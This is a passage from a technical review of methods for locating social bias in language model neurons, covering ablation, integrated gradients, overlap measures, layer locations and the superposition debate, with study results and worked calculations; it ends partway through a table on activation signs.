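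D'Souza found a more extreme mismatch in GPT-2 Small. The study's units are the 768 outputs of each feed-forward block, not the neurons in its wide hidden layer. One unit was about 708,000 times as active on a stereotyped word as on the alternatives, while the typical ratio was between 2 and 3. The extreme ratios may only reflect denominators close to zero. An activation of 0.7 is 700,000 times an activation of 0.000001, but may still be too small to affect the output.

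D'Souza zeroed the 100 highest-scoring feed-forward units one at a time. The likelihood of the stereotyped completion fell by 0.03 per cent on average and 0.38 per cent at most, but it rose in 41 per cent of cases. The measurements cover only StereoSet's fixed completions, so they don't show whether the model would generate different text, although D'Souza discusses the experiment as a test of text generation.

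In a second experiment, D'Souza removed units as a group, this time from the attention heads. A classifier trained to distinguish stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences by their activations was right about 73 per cent of the time for GPT-2 and 80 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B. Without the most useful 5 per cent of units, it did no better than chance. Yet zeroing about 400 high-ranking units inside the models hardly changed the StereoSet score, which went from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama, where 50 is ideal.

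D'Souza attributes this to redundancy, arguing that the bias is already present in the word embeddings and can reach the output by many routes. A classifier could also identify stereotypes from the embeddings 73 per cent of the time. This explanation is plausible, but the units that let a classifier recognise stereotyped text may instead be different from those that make the model prefer it.

### Changing an answer without finding its cause

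Stronger interventions can change a model's behaviour much more. In *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained a classifier to recognise racial groups from the final layer's activations in three models. They then searched the last four layers for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier's, and kept those that promoted words related to the group.

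The test gave the models sentences from clinical notes that mentioned a patient's language or country but not their race. The models had to label each patient as White, Black or African American, or Asian. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Hu and colleagues multiplied positive activations of the "Asian" neurons by −5 and negative ones by 5, which made all of them strongly negative.

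Changing neurons linked to explicit racial terms eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models. Among cases the models had originally misclassified, the share of correct answers rose to 100 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, about 80 per cent in Llama and 75 per cent in Mistral-7B. Changing neurons linked to countries and languages had a weaker effect and left some of the original errors. The strongest setting, a factor of 20, created a new problem because Qwen answered "Unknown" 63 per cent of the time.

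These results show that the neurons can influence the answer, but not that they caused the mistakes. In Llama, the explicit "Asian" neurons had an average activation of −0.59 when the model mislabelled White patients, so multiplying by 5 makes it more negative. Setting them to zero, the usual test of whether a neuron causes a behaviour, might have made "Asian" more likely. The neurons for countries and languages were more active during the errors, at 0.33, but changing them helped less.

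The success rates were also measured only on patients whom the models had misclassified. Suppressing neurons that promote the word "Asian" will probably also make the models give that answer less often for patients who are Asian. An analyst who suppresses a component should therefore test the effect on prompts that the model already answered correctly. Hu and colleagues conclude that manipulating a small set of neurons can't fully explain or control biased behaviour, which seems right.

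### Losing factual knowledge along with the stereotype

Gender is a clear test case for this kind of damage because some gendered answers are correct. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) compared factual prompts, such as "The woman is nice, isn't", where "she" is correct English, with stereotyped ones, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", where "she" assumes the nurse is a woman.

They used integrated gradients to find neurons that contribute to stereotyped answers. Like Shan and Mueller's attribution method, this averages the gradient between zero and the actual activation. They then ablated the top 10 or 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. The table shows the average probability of the expected gender on test prompts, when the alternatives are the opposite gender and a neutral word.

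| Model | Ablation | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 neurons set to zero | 47.0% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 neurons set to their averages | 61.5% | 88.2% |
| OLMo-7B | None | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 50 neurons set to zero | 56.3% | 82.8% |
| OLMo-7B | 50 neurons set to their averages | 49.8% | 57.5% |

In every case, the ablation weakened factual knowledge as well as the stereotype. Replacing activations with zeros did more damage than replacing them with averages in Llama, but far less in OLMo. Ablating random neurons in Llama had no significant effect.

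In Llama, zeroing reduced the model's factual distinction between the genders about four times as much as its stereotyped one, by a rough calculation from the average probabilities. The log-probability gap between the two genders fell from 2.55 to 1.86 on factual prompts and from 0.85 to 0.68 on stereotyped ones. Zeroing looks fairly selective judged by the answers' probabilities alone, since the stereotyped answer lost 21 points and the factual one only 12. But most of the probability that the stereotyped answer lost went to the neutral word, which rose from 3.4 to 29.2 per cent, and the opposite gender also became less likely.

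On StereoSet, the same ablation made the stereotype slightly less likely and the anti-stereotype slightly more likely. Neither change was significant, but the result looks like a small improvement, so a bias benchmark alone would not have revealed the damage. In OLMo, zeroing just five neurons chosen for pronoun prediction also affected grammar. Across the stereotyped pronoun prompts, the number of personal pronouns among the ten most likely next words fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

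Veloso and Schütze also tried removing only neurons that appeared in the stereotyped set and not in the factual ones. Zeroing 50 of these in Llama left factual knowledge intact but slightly raised the probability of the stereotyped answer, from 67.7 to 68.0 per cent, and changed none of the model's preferred answers. Apparently, the neurons with a real effect on the stereotype were those also linked to factual gender.

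The analyst can run the same check for religion by adding factual prompts such as "The Muslim family went to pray at the", where "mosque" should be more likely than "church", along with a Christian version. If removing a component makes the two job interview stories more alike but also makes "mosque" and "church" equally likely for both families, the component carries knowledge of religion that the model also uses in the biased story. Removing a component more specific to the bias would make the interview stories more alike without changing the predicted places of worship.

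## Checking the result against other ways of locating bias

An analyst can also check a component by finding bias-related neurons in the same model with a method that doesn't use factorisation, then comparing the two lists. Agreement is useful evidence if the lists overlap more than expected by chance and the two methods don't share a weakness.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

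J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a component's four strongest neurons are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another method selects 3, 4, 5 and 6. The two lists contain six different neurons and share two of them, so the overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33. The overlap ranges from 0 for lists with no neurons in common to 1 for identical lists.

Lists of different lengths can't have an overlap of 1. If all 50 neurons from a component appear on a list of 500, the overlap is 50/500, or 0.10. The simplest fix is to cut both lists to the same length, and to try several lengths because neuron weights have no natural cut-off.

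Two random lists of a and b neurons, from a model with N neurons, share ab/N on average. For two lists of 50 from Llama-3.1-8B, that is 2,500/458,752, or about 0.005 neurons, so even one shared neuron seems remarkable. But this baseline is too low if both methods favour the same layers. With aₗ and bₗ neurons from layer l on the two lists, and m neurons in each layer, the expected number is:

expected shared neurons = Σₗ aₗbₗ / m

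If 40 neurons on each list come from the last layer, that layer alone gives 1,600/14,336, or about 0.11, which is 20 times the first figure. Some neurons also appear on many lists because they are active on almost any text. The matched random groups used as ablation controls are therefore a better baseline.

### Integrated gap gradients

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, introduced integrated gap gradients (IG²) to find bias neurons in BERT and RoBERTa. Their prompts describe a person and leave the group blank, as in "The Gender of this lonely person is [MASK]". The gap is the difference between the probabilities of two group words, d₁ and d₂, such as "female" and "male". For a neuron with activation a, the score is:

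IG²(a) = a × ∫₀¹ G(αa) dα, where G = ∂|P(d₁) − P(d₂)| / ∂a

G(αa) is the gradient of the gap when the neuron's activation is a fraction α of its actual value. The integral averages this gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value, and the method approximates it with 20 steps. If the activation is 2 and the average gradient is 0.04, the score is 0.08.

If the other neurons in the layer are left unchanged, a neuron's IG² score equals the gap at its actual activation minus the gap when it is set to zero, apart from the error of using 20 steps. IG² therefore uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating a single neuron. Like ablation, it can miss a neuron that contributes to bias, because the neuron gets a low score if others compensate for its removal.

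Liu and colleagues zeroed every neuron whose score was at least a fifth of the highest. On StereoSet, where the ideal stereotype score is 50, this lowered the score from 56.9 to 52.8 for BERT and from 62.5 to 57.4 for RoBERTa. The language modelling score fell by less than one point for both models. Each kind of bias except ethnicity involved fewer than four neurons on average.

Liu and colleagues also compared RoBERTa with FairBERTa, a version retrained on text with altered demographic terms. The first two layers contained 2.9 per cent of the bias neurons in RoBERTa but 26.0 per cent in FairBERTa. The total number of bias neurons hardly changed, so they conclude that retraining moved the neurons without reducing their number. That conclusion is doubtful because the threshold is relative to the highest score, so the method would select some neurons even if every score had fallen by 90 per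 cent.

IG² also differs in that its prompts give the model a trait and measure which group it names, whereas contrast pairs give it a group and measure how it treats the person. Neurons that simply promote the word "female" can therefore score highly under IG². The gap it measures between the two group words also includes any general preference for one of them, which contrast pairs mostly remove by comparing two prompts.

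### The multilingual study

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* applies IG² to newer models and compares it with a method based on activation entropy. The study covers seven types of bias in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. It turns sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs into questions with a blank, such as "[___] are always too sensitive about things", with "Women" and "Men" as the possible answers. Its formula omits the absolute value, so a positive score means that the neuron favours the more stereotyped answer, which makes the score more useful for finding the source of a stereotype.

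Activation entropy measures how selectively a neuron fires. For each type of text, such as sentences with gender bias, age bias or no bias, the method finds how often the neuron is positive. It then scales these rates to add up to 1 and calculates:

entropy = −Σ pᵦ ln pᵦ, summed over the types of text b

With three types of text and scaled rates of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy is about 0.95, below the maximum of 1.10 for equal rates. The method selects neurons with low entropy that fire often on one type of biased text. The unbiased text comes from Wikipedia, so a neuron may respond to writing style rather than bias. In gated models, the method checks only the sign of the gate, which can differ from the sign of the activation.

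The table shows the bias scores on ambiguous BBQ questions after zeroing the neurons that each method selected.

| Model | No change | Entropy neurons zeroed | IG² neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

IG² did better in all three models, which again suggests that a neuron's response to biased text is a poor guide to its effect on the output. The size of the improvement is less certain. The scores cover only the 150 stereotypes that each model showed most strongly at the start, so almost any disruption would probably lower them. The comparison also lacks a baseline of randomly chosen neurons. Llama had the largest reduction in bias but also the largest loss of accuracy on general benchmarks, and a model that answers at random gets a BBQ bias score close to zero.

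To compare languages and types of bias, the study selected 500 neurons for each and measured the share that two lists had in common. A share of o corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of o/(2 − o). The English and Chinese lists for Llama shared 30.6 per cent of their neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.18. Chinese and Filipino shared 12 per cent in Llama and 6.6 per cent in Olmo, the lowest figure for any pair of languages. The 12 per cent overlap is still 60 neurons, whereas two random lists of 500 from Llama's last two layers would share about nine.

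The study suggests that models encode bias differently in languages with less training data. But the Filipino prompts cover only gender and sexual orientation, while the prompts in the other languages cover all seven types of bias. The lower overlap for Filipino could therefore come from this difference in topics. Comparing only the gender and sexual orientation prompts in each language would help separate the two explanations.

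Different types of bias shared between 11.4 and 80.8 per cent of their neurons. The study proposes that gender, nationality and social class are central because their lists of neurons overlap most with the others. The averages support this only in part, since gender had the lowest average overlap of the seven in Gemma, at 36.5 per cent, and religion had the highest in Olmo, at 48.6 per cent. High overlap may also come from features that the prompts share, such as the instruction to fill in a blank. An analyst who finds a component for religious bias should therefore check whether the same neurons appear on the lists for age or disability.

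### Concept vectors and BERT's stereotype neurons

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, used a faster method on GPT-2 Large. They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over 2,000 biographies of people in stereotypically male occupations, and did the same for stereotypically female ones. They fed each average, called a concept vector, into the model as if it were a word. The method zeroes one neuron at a time and compares how the log-probabilities of male and female words change. It calculates these changes directly from the neuron's own layer, so it ignores what later layers would do.

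Zeroing 11 "male" neurons reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the gender of men in biographies from 98.4 to 5.0 per cent. Zeroing one "female" neuron reduced its accuracy for women from 95.1 to 13.9 per cent. On IndiBias, a set of sentence pairs about stereotypes in India, the model originally preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3 per cent of pairs. This fell to 50.3 per cent without the 11 male neurons and 50.1 per cent without 11 female ones.

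Kavuri and colleagues interpret the second result as evidence that the bias was neutralised. But the first result suggests that the model may have lost much of its ability to use gender, which could also make it choose evenly between the sentences. A component that overlaps with this list probably contains neurons for gendered words, and those neurons may or may not be involved in unequal treatment.

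Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, extracted 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs and used GPT-4o mini to write ten prompts for each, with the group masked. They then used integrated gradients to find neurons in four BERT models that raise the probability of the masked group. They found an average of 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 88 when they selected neurons by raw activation.

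The averages reported for one model, BERT-base-cased, allow a rough calculation of the Jaccard overlap between sets of selected neurons. With integrated gradients, the overlap is about 0.43 between prompts for the same stereotype and 0.06 between prompts for different stereotypes. With raw activation, the figures are about 0.53 and 0.39, so this method selects many of the same neurons whatever the stereotype. NMF also works from activations, so it may have the same problem.

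Removing the neurons had less specific effects than the small overlap suggests. In uncased BERT-base, Voria and colleagues report a perplexity increase ratio of 2.34 on prompts for the targeted type of bias and 2.03 on prompts for other types. Higher perplexity also shows only that the model assigned a lower probability to the stereotyped group. That probability may have moved to unrelated words instead of to other groups.

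### Where the bias appears to be

In the multilingual study, most of the IG² neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are in the last two of its 32 layers. Two studies that used other methods point to earlier layers.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, traced bias in GPT-2 Medium. They disrupted the model's response to the group word by adding random noise to its embedding, then restored the original activations at one layer and one token at a time. They measured how much of the difference between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences returned. On 500 StereoSet sentences, restoring feed-forward blocks in the lower layers had the largest effect. For gender, the effect peaked at layer 5.

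Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B to describe patients with particular conditions. The model made 98 per cent of its sarcoidosis patients female, although the figure in US studies is about 64 per cent. They ran the prompt "The patient is Male" and copied the feed-forward activations at "Male" into the other prompt, at the last token of the condition's name. The rewrite score measures the result:

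rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "Male" before the change and p* is the probability after it. If copying raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.5. The effect for gender was strongest at layer 18. The effect for race was spread over layer 4 and layers 18 to 20, and changing 11 neighbouring layers together worked better than changing one. The published version extends the gender result to three models, and Ahsan and colleagues describe gender as highly localised in feed-forward layers.

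| Study | Model | What the score measures | Strongest location |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* | Llama-3.1-8B | A neuron's effect on which group the model names | Layers 31–32 of 32 |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | How much of a stereotype returns when a block is restored | Lower layers at the group word, upper layers just before the completion |
| Ahsan and colleagues | OLMo-7B | Whether copied activations change the patient's gender | Layer 18 of 32 |

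In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, a version of their study of race in clinical notes, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched only the last four layers. Every neuron they found had to be in those layers, so the result can't help settle the question.

### Why the locations differ

Differences between models probably account for some of the disagreement. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, applied one method to three models. The parts they linked to bias were mostly in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, in scattered layers of GPT-2 Large, and in the first 12 and last two layers of Llama-2. But differences between models can't explain all of the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues found both early and late effects in a single model.

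In their results, lower layers mattered most at the group word, while upper layers mattered more at the token just before the stereotyped word. This makes sense if early layers process the group term and later layers turn the result into a prediction. The pattern also fits the multilingual study, which measures effects on the model's answer, and Ahsan and colleagues' experiment, which changes activations at the name of a condition earlier in the prompt. The three studies may describe different stages of the same kind of computation.

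The content of the prompts also matters. In Llama, the multilingual study found that neurons for disability bias were much more concentrated in early layers than those for the other six types. The model and method were the same, so the difference must come from the prompts, though the study had only 61 English pairs about disability.

The choice of measure also favours certain layers. If the score depends on the probability of a group word, neurons near the output that directly promote that word will score highly. Copying activations from "Male" tests where inserted gender information can change the model's output, which may not be where the model's own bias arises, especially since Ahsan and colleagues had to at least double the copied activations to change the patient's gender in the generated descriptions.

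Martra and colleagues used raw activations, so activation scale may partly explain why they found their strongest signal in the final layer. IG² isn't affected in the same way. Doubling a neuron's activation and halving its output vector changes neither the gap with the neuron nor the gap without it, so the neuron's score stays the same. The concentration in the last two layers of Llama therefore needs another explanation.

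Token position and the choice of measure seem to be the best explanations, but no study has tested all the explanations on one model with one set of prompts. An analyst could do this by calculating IG² scores on the contrast pairs separately for each token position. The highest-scoring neurons may be in early layers at the group term and in late layers at the last token. A component could then overlap with one of these sets and not the other, which would indicate the stage at which its neurons act.

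The place where a method finds bias may not be the best place to intervene. Xu and colleagues got their best results by editing the last few blocks, and found that editing the lower ones did more damage to language modelling. In GPT-2 Medium, restoring the lower blocks had the largest effect in the tracing experiment, but editing the last three blocks reduced the stereotype score for gender from 65.6 to 49.4.

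### When the located parts change

Chandna and colleagues studied edges, the connections that carry the output of one attention head or feed-forward block to a later part of the model. They estimated how much the bias measure would change if an edge carried its activation from an altered prompt, in which "Afghan", for example, becomes "Emirati". They then fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences. They report that in all three models the most important edges changed but the bias did not.

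This could happen even if the bias hasn't moved. Several sets of edges may produce the same output, or the ranking may be so noisy that small changes reorder it. The analyst can test for noise by repeating the search on the original model with a different sample of prompts. If two samples from the unchanged model give an overlap of 0.4, an overlap of 0.35 after fine-tuning isn't evidence of a real change.

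The multilingual study found that the distribution of bias neurons across layers stayed nearly constant over eight checkpoints from Olmo's post-training. This is compatible with the Shakespeare result, because individual neurons or edges can change while the share in each layer stays the same. An analyst who finds a component in a base model should still repeat the analysis on any fine-tuned version.

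Wording also had a large effect. The most important edges for "Afghan people are so" had little in common with those for "As expected, Afghan people are so". Demographic and gender bias shared almost no edges, whereas types of bias overlapped heavily in the multilingual study. The prompts may explain this difference, since Chandna and colleagues used completely different sentences for demographic and gender bias.

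The edges were not specific to bias either. Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations on the top edges with those from an altered prompt, and the table shows the results. The language tasks are judging whether sentences are grammatical and finding names in text.

| Model and prompt | Bias | Grammar | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, "Afghan people are so" | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
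| GPT-2 Large, "Afghan people are so" | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large, "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2, "Afghan people are so" | −9.2% | −2.1% | −0.01% |

In GPT-2 Small, much of the reduction in bias may reflect general damage to the model. In GPT-2 Large, adding two words to the prompt changed the result from a small increase in bias to a large reduction. Because the result is so sensitive to wording, an overlap found with a single template is weak evidence.

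### What agreement and disagreement would mean

If a component shares far more neurons with an IG² list than a baseline matched by layer and activity does, the neurons that fire together also affect the output individually, which the factorisation alone can't show. This evidence is stronger if the two methods used different prompts. It is weaker if the analyst chose the component for its high gradient projection, because both methods then rely on gradients of a similar measure and some agreement is expected.

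Both methods could also have found neurons for religion in general. To check this, the analyst can make a second IG² list from factual prompts, such as the one about where a Muslim family goes to pray. If the component overlaps just as much with this list, the agreement is evidence that the neurons encode knowledge about religion and gives no particular reason to link the component to bias.

Overlap may be low because the component's neurons respond to the demographic group without affecting the answer, or because the two methods measured different token positions. The neurons may also be redundant, so that each has a low IG² score even though removing them together would reduce the bias. In that case, the factorisation has found neurons that contribute to the bias but that IG² misses.

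Ablation can help separate these cases. On held-out contrast pairs, the analyst separately removes three equal-sized groups of neurons: those found only by the factorisation, those found only by IG², and those found by both. If removing the first group reduces the bias more than removing matched random neurons does, the component contains relevant neurons that IG² missed. If only removing the second group does so, the component was probably a poor guide to the neurons behind the bias. The shared neurons may not be the best ones to remove, since Shan and Mueller nearly doubled one measure of bias by removing only the features that both of their methods had selected.

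## What groups of neurons can and cannot explain

NMF, IG² and neuron ablation all treat the neuron as the basic unit. If neurons have no stable role of their own, a list of 50 neurons linked to religious bias might be accurate for the test prompts but explain little about the model. Researchers have disagreed about this for years, and several publications in autumn 2026 reopened the argument.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

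The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, where a neuron fires on unrelated concepts, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many neurons. There are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, so they are only nearly perpendicular, and concepts can interfere with each other. The interference stays small because most concepts are absent from any given text. In 2022, researchers published a study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that used toy models to examine how superposition happens.

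A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent one concept with the activations (0.8, 0.6) and another with (0.6, −0.8). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the patterns are perpendicular, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so later layers can read each without interference from the other. Looking at groups helps here. Semi-NMF could in principle recover the two patterns, but ordinary NMF could not, because two non-negative patterns are perpendicular only if they have no neurons in common.

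Superposition is a worse problem. A factorisation with 20 components can describe only 20 patterns, so if hundreds of concepts share the same neurons, most components will mix several concepts. Sparse autoencoders have thousands of directions for this reason.

Some evidence from image models favours groups over single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations of individual neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than explanations based on principal components.

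### Explanations that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked for the sentences that activated each unit most. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels were about characters producing documents or business cards.

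Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for 25 units, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. But they also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for 33 randomly chosen directions. Across the four datasets, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of English, and partly to how BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other.

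Their units were the 768 entries of BERT's final vector, not feed-forward neurons, which probably explains why random directions did just as well. A feed-forward block applies its non-linearity to each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect concepts to line up with neurons. There is no similar reason to expect them to line up with the entries of the vectors between layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues searched for the smallest set of units that controls whether a verb agrees with its subject. The set was about 100 times smaller when they used neuron activations than when they used the blocks' outputs.

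The warning about narrow datasets still applies, because 400 prompts built from 20 templates cover far less of English than Quora does. A component that is strongest on the prompts about Muslim job applicants might be strongest on something quite different in ordinary text. To check, the analyst can keep W fixed, estimate the component's strength on a large and varied collection of text, and read the passages where it is strongest.

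Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such mistakes with a famous one in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which did not correct for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues also mention "reverse inference", which means inferring a mental function from activity in a brain region. This is unreliable because most regions take part in several functions. We make the same kind of inference when we call something a bias component because it is active when the model's output is biased.

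### The case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and in 2019 helped find the circuit that became a standard example of superposition. In the essay, Cammarata calls that example an error.

Part of the argument comes from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If superposition came from a shortage of neurons, changing the architecture alone should not have removed it.

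For language models, the evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

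Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. In one example, a neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected to him. Cammarata reasonably counts such offshoots as related, but a stereotype is also an association between a group and something that often appears near it in the training text. A neuron for Muslims that fired weakly on terrorism might count as having one main job with an offshoot. Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes, they could still be the source of biased treatment.

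In November, Tigges and colleagues published a technical companion on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then clustered these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were polysemantic. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages where the neuron fires apart from random text. When the neurons were ablated, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, although this figure covers only strong activations.

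Comparison with random text is an easy test of a neuron's description. A judge given the description "Islam" could pick out a passage about a mosque, but the description wouldn't help predict whether the neuron fires more strongly when a Muslim applies for a job than when a Muslim catches a train.

Two other studies give reason for caution about description scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 neurons and then use each description to sort 20 new examples by whether the neuron was active or silent. Neurons in a small model designed so that few fire at once scored 0.866, 43 per cent higher than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model therefore scored about 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. A neuron can also score highly and still have several roles. Bağcı and colleagues describe one in Gemma 3 270M that scored 0.93 on an automated test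 even though it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

The results may also depend on the choice of texts, which is Bolukbasi's problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but asks which texts it used, and whether the results would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The same question applies to contrast pairs, although they are less unusual than these examples.

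### How many neurons a prediction needs

The strongest numerical challenge, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns the finding by Tigges and colleagues that dropping most of Qwen3.6's weak activations raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. Qwen3.6 is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward sub-blocks, but their test left unchanged one sub-block that processes every token. With that sub-block included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

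inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. The table shows the families without experts.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

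The share of neurons fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3, but the number rose because larger models have many more neurons. A group of 50 looks tiny compared with 286,000 neurons.

That count is for keeping the model's predictions on general text almost unchanged, though, and a single behaviour may need far fewer. For subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200. They tested the selected neurons, which they call a circuit, in two ways. Let m be the size of the behaviour:

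faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m in the full model − m with no neurons)

Completeness is the same fraction measured with the circuit replaced by average activations and everything else kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

The same test works for a component. Suppose the bias difference is 0.9 in the full model, 0.1 with every neuron set to its average, 0.5 when only the component's neurons keep their real activations, and 0.58 when only those neurons are set to their averages. Faithfulness is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and completeness is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. The component can produce half of the difference by itself, but most of the difference remains without it. Ordinary ablation would measure only completeness.

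*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applied similar tests to groups of neurons without deciding in advance what the groups were for. In one case, a prediction stayed largely intact when the study removed every neuron in six layers except six neurons and four others that are always on. But many prompts remained unexplained, which may mean that some computations depend on more than a few neurons. Nobody knows whether biased treatment is more like subject–verb agreement or more like those unexplained prompts. The second seems more likely, because agreement follows a simple rule, whereas a stereotype may draw on many loose associations.

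### Firing together and adding the same thing

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

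Neurons' outputs were read with the J-lens, a tool that estimates how a change at one layer affects later processing by averaging over many token positions. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

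Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the J-lens's average. They built an improved version that mostly discards them. The 1 per cent figure is therefore an estimate.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, it applies to single neurons, not to NMF components. NMF groups neurons by when they fire, and neurons that fire together can have different effects on the output. On the job interview prompts, a neuron that promotes words about suspicion could end up in the same component as one that promotes a comma. Conversely, two neurons may both promote suspicion, one in stories about jobs and the other in stories about airports. Because they never fire together, NMF is unlikely to group them, although they contribute to the same bias.

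The analyst can check how far a component's neurons agree by comparing the length of their combined output with the total of their separate lengths:

agreement = ‖w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …‖ / (|w₁|‖v₁‖ + |w₂|‖v₂‖ + …)

The result is 1 if every neuron's contribution points in the same direction. It is 0.1 for 100 neurons with contributions of equal length in perpendicular directions, and lower if the contributions cancel. Neurons' outputs seem to keep their meaning across most layers, so it is reasonable to calculate this for a whole stacked component as well as layer by layer. If agreement is low, clustering the contributions wᵢvᵢ should show whether the component contains a smaller group whose contributions do agree. Low agreement may partly explain the modest steering scores that Shafran and colleagues obtained, though they didn't measure it.

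Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by both their inputs and their outputs in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods. These results are encouraging for neuron-based analysis and suggest that an analyst should select components by both criteria.

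### What the sign of an activation means

The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. Clipping negative activations would therefore erase its main role.

The table shows how the gate and the up-projection together set the sign when the gate uses SiLU.

| Gate input | Up-projection | Activation |
|---|---|---|
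| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
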